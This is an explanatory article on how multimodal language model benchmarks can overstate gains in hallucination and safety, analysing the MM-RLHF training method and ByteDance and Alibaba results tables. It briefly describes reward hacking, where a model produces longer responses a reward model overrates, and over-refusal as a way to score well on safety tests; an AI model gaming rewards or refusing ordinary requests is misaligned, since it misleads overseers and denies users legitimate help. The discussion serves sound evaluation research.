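# Do gains across many benchmarks show that multimodal language models hallucinate less and are safer?

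## What the benchmarks measure and what overfitting can mean

A multimodal language model takes images, and sometimes video or audio, along with text, and answers in text. A user can ask it what is in a photograph or what follows from the figures in a chart. Such models have two well-known failings: they hallucinate, meaning that they produce output that the image contradicts or does not support, and they sometimes give harmful answers to people who should not get them. Developers track both failings with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A developer presenting a new model or training method usually reports scores on many benchmarks in one table, next to those of older models. Whether higher scores show a better model depends on what each benchmark measures and how the gain came about.

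### Building and training a model

The usual design has three parts, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A connector, which is a smaller network, converts those numbers into something the language model can process in the same way as words. The language model then produces the text. The connector can be as simple as the one in MiniGPT-4, an early open model, which is a single layer between an encoder and a language model whose weights stay fixed, as Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

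Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, on very large collections of images and text, and then train the joined system on captioned pictures (pretraining). In the next stage, instruction tuning, the model learns from examples that each contain an image, a question about it, and a good answer. Li and colleagues observed that most of the instruction data of the time came from MSCOCO (COCO), a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Two of the standard hallucination tests also take their photographs from COCO.

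Many developers add a stage of preference training. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, showed crowdworkers an image, a conversation and two candidate responses, and told them to pick the response with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. From 10,000 such choices they trained a reward model $r$, which gives a number to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ about an image $I$. Training minimises

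$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_{\text{better}})-r(I,x,y_{\text{worse}})\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred response gets a much higher number than the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the multimodal model $\pi$ to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(I,x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big).$$

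The second term penalizes drift away from the starting model, with weight $\beta$. It guards against reward hacking, where the model finds responses, such as longer ones, that the reward model overrates but people do not prefer. Benchmarks are vulnerable to a similar problem because they also replace human judgement with an automatic score.

### The scores in a results table

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) separates contradictions of the image from contradictions of world knowledge. Only contradictions of the image count as hallucination here. They can concern objects (apples described as peaches), attributes (a clock's shape misdescribed) or the whole scene (a thing on the left described as being on the right). The two oldest tests in common use cover only objects.

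POPE is a test made up of yes/no questions about photographs, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Li and colleagues took 500 COCO photographs and wrote six questions for each, three about objects in the picture and three about absent objects. The test has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects were chosen: at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a keyboard where there is a laptop. The full test adds two more image collections and has 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

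Let $h$ be the share of present objects for which the model answers yes, and $f$ the share of absent objects for which it also answers yes. Half the questions are of each kind, so

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{h+(1-f)}{2},\qquad \text{yes-rate}=\frac{h+f}{2},\qquad F_1=\frac{2h}{1+h+f}.$$

$F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of yes answers that are right, $h/(h+f)$) and recall ($h$). A model that answers yes to everything, as one model in the original study did, gets 50% accuracy and an $F_1$ of 66.7%. A model can therefore get an $F_1$ in the high sixties without using the image at all.

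CHAIR scores free captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. A program searches the caption for the 80 COCO objects, with a list of synonyms ("player" counts as a person), and checks each against the objects that human annotators outlined in the picture or mentioned in their own captions. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

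$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

In their example, a caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image shows no bench. One of the three objects is false, so the per-object score is 0.33 and the per-caption score is 1. Researchers now tend to apply the test to much longer text. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that requests a detailed description and allows 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Neither formula penalises omissions, wrong colours or invented objects outside the 80 categories.

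Sun and colleagues' MMHal-Bench has 96 open questions of eight types, and a language model grades the answers. One item shows a slice of plain toast with the question "Is the jam on the bread made of strawberry?" The grader gets a list of the things in the picture, the question, a human-written answer and the model's response, but not the image itself. It rates the response from 0 to 6. Ratings of 0 to 2 mean that the response contains a hallucination, and 3 to 6 that it does not; within each band, more informative responses rate higher. Developers report the mean rating and the hallucination rate, which is the share of responses rated below 3. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) uses the original grading prompt with a newer grader.

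On this scale, an uninformative response without errors gets a 3, while an informative one with a single false detail gets at most a 2. Sun and colleagues concede that short or evasive responses can score well. They also designed the questions to make a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA hallucinate, so that model's score is an artificially low baseline for comparison.

Reasoning and general vision tests mostly use multiple choice and are scored by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. MMBench, for example, has 2,974 questions across 20 abilities. A question of this kind might show a diagram of a food web and ask which of four animals would go hungry if the grasshoppers died out. Blind guessing among four options yields 25%, so that is the baseline.

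Safety benchmarks use two scores that are hard to interpret separately. The attack success rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of harmful requests, so lower is safer. A harmful request might pair a photograph of a front-door lock with a question about how to get past it while the owners are out. A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero, so the refusal rate matters too. This is the number of refusals divided by the number of requests. A high refusal rate is good on harmful requests, but on harmless ones, such as asking which replacement key to order for the lock in the same photograph, it is over-refusal.

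### What would make a gain real

A gain is a real improvement if it holds on new items, if the model needs the image to achieve it, and if it brings no unreported loss elsewhere. A model that hallucinates less because it describes less, or that resists attacks because it also refuses ordinary requests, may still be worth having, but the results table should include those losses.

These conditions are based on the idea of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives the example of mathematics, where people care whether a model can do mathematics and not much about how it does on a particular set of problems.

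"Overfitting", in the loose sense, covers every score gain that fails to carry over to new items testing the same ability. There is also a strict sense. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of image classifiers, describes it as the gap between accuracy on the test set and accuracy on the underlying distribution, meaning the whole population of items from which the test set is a sample. To keep the two apart, write $S$ for the score on the published items, $D$ for the score on fresh items made in the same way from the same source, and $N$ for the score on items that test the same ability but come from elsewhere and have another form. Then the change in the published score splits as

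$$\Delta S=(\Delta S-\Delta D)+(\Delta D-\Delta N)+\Delta N.$$

The first bracket is overfitting in the strict sense. The second is a failure of construct validity, a gain on this style of test without a matching gain in the ability. The remaining term, $\Delta N$, is closest to the real improvement, but a published table contains only $S$.

### Five ways to a misleading gain

Contamination occurs when a test item's question, answer, image or all three leak into the training data. This can happen without bad faith, as Bean and colleagues stress, because training data and many benchmarks both come from the open web. Memorising an answer improves a model's score only on that item.

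A developer can also train on data from the test's own source without reusing any test items. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model on roughly 160,000 yes/no questions about objects in COCO photographs, then reported a better POPE score as a reduction in hallucination. This training made POPE an in-distribution test, one whose items come from the same source as the training data. The gain would probably hold on new COCO questions, but it is much less clear that it would hold on medical scans or in long descriptions rather than yes/no answers. The paper also tried training on a different task, RefCOCO, which is a harder check, although RefCOCO uses COCO photographs too. CHAIR also draws on COCO, so POPE and CHAIR scores may improve together because of the shared source, in which case their agreement is weak evidence. Sun and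 colleagues avoided this problem for MMHal-Bench by taking photographs from another collection, OpenImages, and writing new questions.

A model can also score well through shortcuts, which are cues in an item that give away the answer without the ability being tested. If POPE's absent objects are drawn at random, a model can usually answer a question about a zebra in a kitchen without looking at the image. This is one reason to prefer the versions with frequent and co-occurring objects. Language alone supplies many such cues. Rohrbach and colleagues show a caption that adds a fork to a plate of broccoli because those words tend to go together. The same word association would have been scored as correct if the photograph had included a fork. Testers can check for these cues directly with the blind score, which is a model's score without the images.

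A change in how readily a model answers yes can change its score even if what it detects stays the same. Suppose a model's internal confidence that an object is present is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around a mean of 2 for present objects and 0 for absent ones. If it answers yes above a confidence of 0, then $h$ is 0.98, $f$ is 0.50 and POPE accuracy is 74%. Raising the threshold to 1 increases accuracy to 84%, only because the model says yes less often. This improvement has some value because users do ask yes/no questions and a model that always agrees with them is unhelpful, but it is not evidence of better vision.

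Caption length similarly affects scores on CHAIR. If every object a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of being false, 40% of captions with ten objects contain at least one hallucination, compared with 14% of captions with three objects. The per-object score stays at 5% in this simple case, but shorter captions lower it too if the model is less sure of the objects it mentions last. Refusal has a similar effect on safety test scores.

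Finally, developers can choose after seeing the test scores. They may pick the training settings or the saved version of the model that did best on the benchmark, or leave out benchmarks where the new method lost. This can have a large effect on a small test. With 96 questions and a hallucination rate near 50%, chance alone moves the rate by about five percentage points (one standard error), and the best of ten equally good versions would look about eight points better than their average if their errors were independent. Versions tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, so the true figure is lower. Bean and colleagues argue that the same selection can happen across a whole field, as researchers keep the techniques that suit a popular benchmark and drop the rest. However, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found no diminishing returns from years of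 test-set reuse on two image classification benchmarks. Those benchmarks each have at least 10,000 test images, so the result is weak evidence about a test with 96 questions.

### Why the remedies differ

Training on leaked test items and making choices after seeing the scores are overfitting in the strict sense. Both fit the model to the particular items in the published set, so testing on new items from the same source reveals them. A test set that developers cannot see or tune on prevents much of this overfitting.

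Writing new items of the same kind doesn't stop models from scoring well through shortcuts or answering habits. A model that gains on POPE by adjusting how readily it answers "yes" would gain as much on a new batch of POPE questions. These are failures of construct validity, and fixing them requires changing the items or adding a second measurement, such as withholding the images, reversing the question so that the right answer flips, comparing captions of equal length, or reporting over-refusal alongside the attack success rate.

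Training on data from the same source as the test falls between the two. The gain also appears on new items from that source, so it is not strict overfitting, and the score may be a good measure of performance on COCO photographs. But it does not show that the model hallucinates less in general, which can only be tested with images and question formats from other sources.

A repeatable benchmark score need not be valid. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish reliability, whether results stay the same when a test is repeated or reworded, from validity, which they check by inspecting the items and comparing the automatic scores with human evaluation. POPE scores were almost identical on a repeat, yet more than a tenth of the POPE items they inspected were faulty, mainly because of errors in the COCO annotations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point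 that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, because a reliable benchmark can still leave out much of what its name suggests it covers.

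## MM-RLHF: one training method reported on 27 benchmarks

Researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several other institutions published the training method *MM-RLHF* in February 2025. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier preference training had helped multimodal models only in narrow areas, such as hallucination or conversation, and that better data could improve them almost everywhere. They trained three small open models, LLaVA-OV-7B, LLaVA-OV-0.5B and InternVL-1B (the numbers give their size in billions of parameters), and tested them on 27 benchmarks in ten domains, reporting about fifty rows of results. Their headline figures for LLaVA-OV-7B, the largest model, are a 19.5% increase in conversational ability and a 60% improvement in safety.

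### From ten million questions to 120,000 comparisons

The team started with more than 10 million questions about images, taken from five existing collections, and added questions about videos and about safety. Over 80% of the image questions called for short answers, so the team resampled them to get long-answer, short-answer and multiple-choice questions in a ratio of roughly 4:5:1. They also sorted the images into 100 clusters by visual similarity and drew from every cluster to keep the original pool's variety. This left 29,997 questions: 23,763 about images, 4,235 about videos and 1,999 about safety.

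Several much larger models then answered each question. For images and safety, these were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OV-72B. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, wrote down their reasons, and ranked the answers. If all the answers were equally poor, the annotator wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, the annotator put errors into one. Any two answers with different ranks form a training pair, so four answers can yield up to six pairs. There are more than 120,000 pairs in total.

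The public release may be smaller than the dataset used in the published experiment. Kwai-YuanQi's *MM-RLHF* (2025), the project's code page, advertises 120,000 samples but lists 20,000 instructions and 80,000 comparison pairs. Training on the released files may therefore not reproduce the experiment exactly.

### A reward model that writes a critique first

Zhang and colleagues' reward model does not go straight to a number. It first writes a critique $c$ of the answer $y$ to a question $x$ (which here includes the image), then computes a score $r(x,y,c)$ from all three. It trains on two losses added together:

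$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(c_t \mid c_{<t},x,y)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,c_w)-r(x,y_l,c_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the annotators preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The first loss trains the model to reproduce, word by word, critiques that GPT-4o expanded from the annotators' written reasons. The second is the standard reward-model loss on ranked pairs. The scoring part uses these expanded critiques during training, but in use it relies on critiques the model writes itself.

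The critiques seem to help. On 170 pairs sampled from the MM-RLHF dataset, the reward model picks the preferred answer 85% of the time, compared with 75% for a version trained without critiques and 74% for GPT-4o. But this test uses the same question sources and annotators as the training data. On VL-RewardBench, which another team built, the model averages 51% across three categories and GPT-4o averages 62%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score of LLaVA-Critic, an earlier reward model, on their test to overfitting. Their own model has a similar problem, since its lead over GPT-4o doesn't carry over to VL-RewardBench.

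Some of that weakness comes from the data. *R1-Reward* (2025) reports that the same design scored 60.8% overall on VL-RewardBench when trained on a different collection of 200,000 examples, up from 50.2% with the MM-RLHF data. The score on MM-RLHF's own test is similar in *BaseReward* (2025), which lists it as 82% instead of 85%, a difference of about five pairs.

### Weighting the pairs by reward margin

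The last step trains the multimodal model itself. Zhang and colleagues started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the ranked pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. For each pair, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The bracket measures how far the model $\pi$ has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the other, compared with the starting model. Ordinary DPO uses one value of $\beta$ for every pair. The new version, MM-DPO, raises it for pairs that the reward model finds easy to tell apart:

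$$\beta(\delta)=\beta_0\left(1+w\left(1-e^{-k\delta}\right)\right),\qquad \delta=r(y_w)-r(y_l).$$

With the default settings of $\beta_0=0.1$ and $w=k=0.5$, a pair with a reward margin $\delta$ of 0 gets a $\beta$ of 0.100, a margin of 1 gives 0.120, and a margin of 4 gives 0.143. No pair can exceed 0.150. At the start of training, the bracket is zero and the size of each update is proportional to $\beta$, so the clearest pair counts at most 1.5 times as much as an ambiguous one. This adjustment is fairly small, so I expect the human rankings to matter more than the weighting.

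The team also made choices that could have raised the published scores. They searched over five learning rates and five weights for an extra stabilising term, and they compared values of $w$ and $k$ by average benchmark performance. They report that the best settings varied between models and between benchmarks. This kind of tuning could explain gains of a few tenths of a point, but not a 20-point gain.

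### Results by domain

The table shows selected results for LLaVA-OV-7B. Scores are percentages except for the LLaVA-Wild score, which is relative to a reference answer, and the MMHal-Bench rating, which runs from 0 to 6.

| Domain | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | LLaVA-Wild, overall | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| Conversation | WildVision win rate | 15.2 | 37.2 |
| General knowledge | MMBench (Chinese) | 80.49 | 80.67 |
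| General knowledge | MMStar | 61.80 | 62.58 |
| Charts and documents | DocVQA | 84.34 | 86.11 |
| Charts and documents | AI2D | 81.41 | 81.22 |
| Reading text in images | OCRBench | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics | MathVerse | 16.37 | 18.53 |
| High resolution | MME-RealWorld (English) | 48.36 | 46.95 |
| High resolution | MME-RealWorld (Chinese) | 54.01 | 53.39 |
| High resolution | RealWorldQA | 66.41 | 65.75 |
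| Hallucination | POPE, co-occurring objects | 87.08 | 87.68 |
| Hallucination | MMHal-Bench rating | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| Hallucination | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (lower is better) | 38.54 | 38.54 |
| Video | Video-MME with captions | 61.61 | 61.81 |
| Multiple images | MMMU-Pro (vision) | 14.51 | 15.84 |
| Safety | Average unsafety (lower is better) | 40.2 | 13.9 |

Outside safety, the full results have 39 rows for this model. It improves on 33, gets worse on five and stays the same on one. Eight of the improvements are smaller than half a percentage point.

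The reported gains do not seem to come from understating the original model's scores. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) lists LLaVA-OV-7B without MM-RLHF at 61.7% on MMStar and 54.0% on the Chinese version of MME-RealWorld, almost exactly the baselines Zhang and colleagues used.

All seven conversation rows rise, and the WildVision win rate, which comes from head-to-head comparisons of answers, more than doubles. Relative to their starting values, the other six rows rise by about 10% on average, and including the win rate raises that average to 29%. The advertised gain of 19.5% matches neither figure, and the paper's introduction gives different numbers, 11% for conversation and 57% for safety. Zhang and colleagues kept the mention of 27 benchmarks in their abstract for ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, but dropped the percentages.

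GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers in these tests. It had also written some of the answers the model was trained on, so part of the gain could come from the model learning a style that GPT-4o rates highly. The video results fit this explanation. On VideoChatGPT, which has open-ended answers, the rating rises from 2.87 to 3.22, while the two Video-MME scores, from multiple-choice questions, rise by only 0.20 and 0.04 points. The gain could also come from the human rankings of the training answers, since learning from them should make the model better at writing answers people prefer. That would help users even if the model's visual perception did not improve.

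General knowledge scores hardly change, and three of the four chart and document scores change by half a point or less. One of the image collections was LLaVA-OV's instruction data, which the model had already been trained on, so there may have been little left to gain. The rises on OCRBench (7.0 points) and MathVerse (2.2 points) are better evidence of a wider improvement because these questions have definite answers. Even on these benchmarks, though, a model can score higher by giving its answer in the expected format more often.

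High resolution is the only domain where every score falls, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Zhang and colleagues describe this as limited gains and suggest that their data contained too few very large images. All three scores also fall for LLaVA-OV-0.5B, while two rise for InternVL-1B.

### Hallucination: a better rating at the same rate

On MMHal-Bench, the average rating rises from 3.22 to 4.08, one of the largest changes in the table, but the hallucination rate stays at 38.54%. With 96 questions, that is 37 hallucinated answers both before and after training, though not necessarily to the same questions.

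Both results can be true because the rating also depends on how informative an answer is. With 37 answers rated 2 or lower, the other 59 must average at least about 5.4 for the mean to reach 4.08. The trained model therefore gives fuller answers when it is right, but it is not right more often. The two measures can also rank models differently. Before MM-RLHF training, LLaVA-OV-0.5B had a higher rating than LLaVA-OV-7B (3.33 against 3.22) but also a higher hallucination rate (48.96% against 38.54%).

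This matters because researchers sometimes report the rating alone. *Learning What Matters* (2026), for example, says a higher MMHal-Bench score indicates a lower rate of hallucination. The rating also seems to vary more between teams than the hallucination rate does. *DA-DPO* (2026) lists the untrained LLaVA-OV-7B at 2.76, well below Zhang and colleagues' 3.22, but reports a similar hallucination rate, 37%. Differences in grading could explain the gap in ratings, which is about half as large as the reported improvement.

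Scores on the other hallucination tests improve slightly. POPE scores rise by 0.60 points with co-occurring objects, 0.70 with frequent objects and 1.02 with random ones. If these are accuracies, the gains equal 18 to 31 more correct answers out of 3,000 in each version. Zhang and colleagues don't report yes-rates, so the gains could come from a slight change in how readily the model answers yes. On CHAIR, the per-caption score falls from 44.00% to 41.67% and the per-object score from 8.52% to 7.69%. These falls are more encouraging, but without caption lengths it is hard to rule out that the trained model just mentions fewer doubtful objects.

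### Where the safety gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues built the safety benchmark from two existing sources. Nine of its eleven rows come from MultiTrust, a broad test of trustworthiness, and two from VLGuard, a collection of harmful images and instructions. VLGuard is also one of the main sources of the safety training data.

The two VLGuard rows improve the most. When a harmless image comes with a harmful instruction, the share of requests that the model fails to refuse drops from 60.4% to 10.6%. When the image is harmful, the share drops from 80.1% to 24.2%. Average unsafety is the unweighted mean of six rows, so these two account for $(49.8+55.9)/6=17.6$ points of the 26.3-point fall, or about two thirds. The average of the other four rows also falls by about half, from 25.2 to 12.1.

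It is unclear whether the model trained on any of the test items. VLGuard has a separate test set, which *SafeGRPO* (2025) used, but Zhang and colleagues don't say which part of VLGuard they trained on. Their two test rows contain 558 and 442 items, or 1,000 in total. This fits a complete test set better than a selection from the training data, but it isn't conclusive. Even if the training and test items were separate, VLGuard would still be an in-distribution test.

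VLGuard also influenced the training data beyond its own examples. The team built another 850 safety examples from three other collections, covering jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), privacy and discrimination, hacking, violence and self-injury. They wrote the questions with VLGuard's question-generation prompts, so the trained model had extra practice with questions in the style of the test.

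The MultiTrust results are a more independent check. The success rate of jailbreaks that combine images and text falls from 41.2% to 8.3%, a drop that is hard to attribute to familiarity with VLGuard. The success rate of harmful instructions written inside a picture falls from 5.8% to zero. On a third jailbreak test, the rate falls from 16.7% to zero, but the test has only 18 prompts, so the change is three answers.

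Training on adversarial images, which contain tiny pixel changes meant to mislead a model, helped much less. The team added 500 such images after checking by hand that they made LLaVA-OV-7B hallucinate. On MultiTrust's adversarial images, the share of descriptions that include the attacker's chosen content worsened slightly, from 37% to 40%, while the share that still describe the original picture rose from 66.5% to 70%. Training on adversarial images made one way seems to have given little protection against those made in other ways.

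No row measures over-refusal directly, and five of the eleven (the two VLGuard rows and three from MultiTrust) count refusal as a success. The score for recognising dangerous items and assessing risk falls from 82% to 76%. But a model that had started refusing everything would probably not have gained so much in conversation.

The smaller models benefit less. Zhang and colleagues write that training reduces unsafe behaviour by at least 50%, but LLaVA-OV-0.5B's average falls only from 65.4 to 47.1. They print a fall from 46.6 to 38.9 for InternVL-1B. The individual rows for InternVL-1B average 32.1 after training, but even that is a reduction of less than a third.

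### The case for generalisation

Zhang and colleagues' main argument that the training generalises is that all three models improved on both multi-image benchmarks, although the training data contained no dedicated examples of questions about several images. They attribute the improvement to the diversity of the data.

LLaVA-OV-7B gains 0.27 and 1.33 points, with the larger gain on a version of MMMU-Pro that puts the question inside an image. A model could gain there by reading text in images better, without getting any better at comparing pictures, and LLaVA-OV-7B did improve on OCRBench. InternVL-1B's score on that version of MMMU-Pro rises from 1.11% to 1.52%. Random guessing among ten options would score about 10%, so this model mostly failed to give usable answers both before and after training.

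The consistency across models is stronger support. Of the 39 rows outside safety, 33 improve for LLaVA-OV-7B, 35 for LLaVA-OV-0.5B and 33 for InternVL-1B. Together with the MultiTrust jailbreak results, this makes it unlikely that training on familiar test sources explains the whole table. But most gains outside conversation and safety are small, and the three models share training data and tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be.

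### A test by another team

In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their own safety method with MM-DPO, which they applied to two other models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They measured attack success rates on four benchmarks, including SafeMT, where the harmful request develops over an eight-turn conversation.

| Attack success rate (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | After MM-DPO | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before | After MM-DPO |
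|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMT | 48.9 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 47.1 |
| JailbreakV | 44.3 | 33.8 | 74.9 | 75.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 48.6 | 41.8 | 61.9 | 48.2 |
| MMSafe-PO | 14.6 | 14.9 | 17.8 | 15.6 |

Six of the eight rates fall and two rise slightly. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the reduction is about 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 8% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, much smaller than the 65% fall in average unsafety that Zhang and colleagues measured on LLaVA-OV-7B. GPT-4o judged the trained models more helpful than the originals in seven of the eight comparisons, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from blanket refusal.

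The broader gains did not carry over to the two models. On six tests of conversation and reasoning, eight of their twelve scores fell. LLaVA-NeXT-7B dropped from 14.0% to 11.2% on MathVerse, a benchmark where all three of Zhang and colleagues' models had improved.

Zhu and colleagues had an interest in their own method performing better, and they ran each benchmark only once. They list just 16,300 training examples for MM-DPO, so they may not have used the full dataset, and different base models may need different settings. Their results are therefore not a direct re-test of the published LLaVA-OV-7B. They do suggest that some of the safety gain transfers to new models and new attacks, though the gain is much smaller than originally reported.

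## How model developers report dozens of multimodal scores

Companies that release multimodal models often publish even broader tables than the one for MM-RLHF. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published scores for its new model Seed1.5-VL in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The headline claim in ByteDance Seed's *First Release of Seed VLM Tech Report* (2025) was that the model had the best result on 38 of 60 public benchmarks. Six months later, Alibaba's Qwen team published a table with 66 rows in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

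| | Seed1.5-VL | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| Benchmark rows | 60 | 66 |
| Hallucination tests | 1 | 1 |
| Safety tests | 0 | 0 |
| Rows with the highest score | 38, one of them tied | 41, seven of them with no rival score |
| Score on HallusionBench, the hallucination test | 60.3 | 66.7 |
| Best rival on HallusionBench | 63.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.7 (GPT-5) |

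Less than 2% of each table concerns hallucination and none of it concerns safety, so neither table is evidence that a model is safer. The companies may still have tested for safety, since developers often put those results in a separate document called a system card.

### Why developers want broad tables

Developers report many scores partly to cover a wide range of abilities. ByteDance's 60 benchmarks test abilities ranging from reading charts to operating a phone, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. The company also keeps an internal benchmark of more than 12,000 items, sorted into dozens of narrow abilities, which its developers use to find weaknesses and decide what to work on next.

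Public benchmarks also let readers compare models from different companies. ByteDance scored Seed1.5-VL mostly with the official rules or those of OpenCompass, an open evaluation toolkit. Alibaba ran many of the same tests on Qwen3-VL, so readers can compare the two models even though neither company published that comparison.

Developers also use broad tables to check whether improving one ability has weakened another. Adding vision to a language model could weaken its text abilities, so the Qwen team compared Qwen3-VL with its text-only counterpart on 17 text benchmarks. The non-thinking version of the largest model, which answers without first writing out a long chain of reasoning, scored lower than its counterpart on 12 of them. Most of the losses were small, but on PolyMATH, a multilingual mathematics test, it scored 45.1 against the text-only model's 50.2. On a mathematics competition,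 it scored about four points higher.

The same kind of check is useful after release. For *Qwen3.8 Flash Next AWQ*, a compressed version of a 2026 Qwen model, the developers ran 148 paired cases and found none that the baseline got right and the compressed version got wrong. A regression check only has to detect damage, so it can work well with old or familiar tests that would be poor evidence of a new ability.

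### How a win count depends on the rivals

Let $s_b$ be the new model's score on benchmark $b$ and $s_{r,b}$ the score of rival $r$. If higher scores are better, the number of outright wins on $n$ benchmarks is

$$k=\sum_{b=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[s_b>\max_{r\in R}s_{r,b}\right],$$

where the bracketed condition counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, and $R$ is the set of rivals in the table. Removing a rival can only raise $k$ or leave it unchanged. An invented example shows how large the effect can be:

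| Test | New model | Rival P | Rival Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 82 | 85 | 78 |
| Counting | 74 | 70 | 71 |
| Mathematics | 66 | 69 | 60 |
| Hallucination | 61 | 64 | 58 |
| Video | 70 | 66 | 73 |

The new model scores highest on one of the five tests, the counting test. Without rival P in the comparison, it would be highest on four of the five with the same scores. The choice of benchmarks also affects the count. If the developer replaced the counting test with three similar ones, the new model would probably score highest on all three, giving it three of seven.

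ByteDance's real table works in much the same way. Seed1.5-VL has the top score on 21 of the 34 image benchmarks, including a three-way tie. Without Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the table, it would have the top score on eight more, including HallusionBench. To its credit, ByteDance chose a strong version of Gemini. It used the March 2025 preview because the newer May preview scored lower on MMMU, a test of university-level questions. Its choice of OpenAI model was less demanding. The table of public image benchmarks includes o1 but not o4-mini, which scored slightly higher than o1 on ByteDance's internal benchmark.

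Alibaba left ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL out of its table. With the scores ByteDance had published six months earlier, Seed1.5-VL would take the lead from Qwen3-VL on three benchmarks and tie it on a fourth. Alibaba's table lists no rival score for one of the three, a test of operating Windows.

A model with two modes also has two chances at the top score on each benchmark. ByteDance tested Seed1.5-VL with and without extended reasoning ("thinking") and counted the better score. The thinking mode alone would have led outright on 18 image benchmarks and tied on one. More recent models offer more settings. Users of Qwen4-35B-A3B can choose among four levels of reasoning effort or turn reasoning off, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

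Even so, having two modes does not fully explain how many tests Seed1.5-VL wins. The image table has seven columns of scores, two for Seed1.5-VL and five for rivals. If all seven were equally good and the wins fell at random, Seed1.5-VL would win about 10 of the 34 tests, but it wins 21. The count is reasonable evidence that Seed1.5-VL was a strong model for its time. It is much weaker evidence about any particular ability, because a lead of 0.1 points on a counting test adds as much to the count as a lead of 19 points on judging depth, and the size of the model's losses is left out. For example, Seed1.5-VL is almost ten points behind Gemini on the reasoning questions of CharXiv, a chart test.

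### Who ran the rivals, and under what conditions

ByteDance collected 33 of Gemini's 34 image scores itself, through Google's paid interface, in April 2025. A developer that tests its rivals' models can keep the conditions equal, but it knows its own model much better than theirs. ByteDance made some effort to be fair. When it noticed that o1 sometimes lost marks on a mathematics test for writing "2kg" where the answer key had "2", it wrote a prompt to prevent this and used the same prompt for Seed1.5-VL and Gemini.

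On LVIS-MG, a test of locating several objects in a picture, four of Seed1.5-VL's five rivals have no valid score because they did not follow the required answer format. Seed1.5-VL won, but the only rival it outscored was Gemini.

ByteDance could not run every rival on every video test, so it compared Seed1.5-VL with the best earlier score it could find. This makes at least one of the 38 wins doubtful. The total reaches 38 only if it includes Video-MMMU, a test of learning from lecture videos. The table lists Seed1.5-VL at 81.4 on this test and the previous best at 76.7. But ByteDance says in its discussion of the results that Seed1.5-VL trails Gemini 2.5 Pro on video reasoning, and Alibaba later listed Gemini at 83.6 on Video-MMMU.

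The Qwen team took some rival models' scores from other sources. Eleven of the Gemini scores it marks as coming from a technical report, including the 63.7 on HallusionBench, are identical to those ByteDance collected in April 2025. Qwen3-VL's three-point lead over Gemini on hallucination therefore seems likely to be over a preview version that ByteDance tested seven months earlier.

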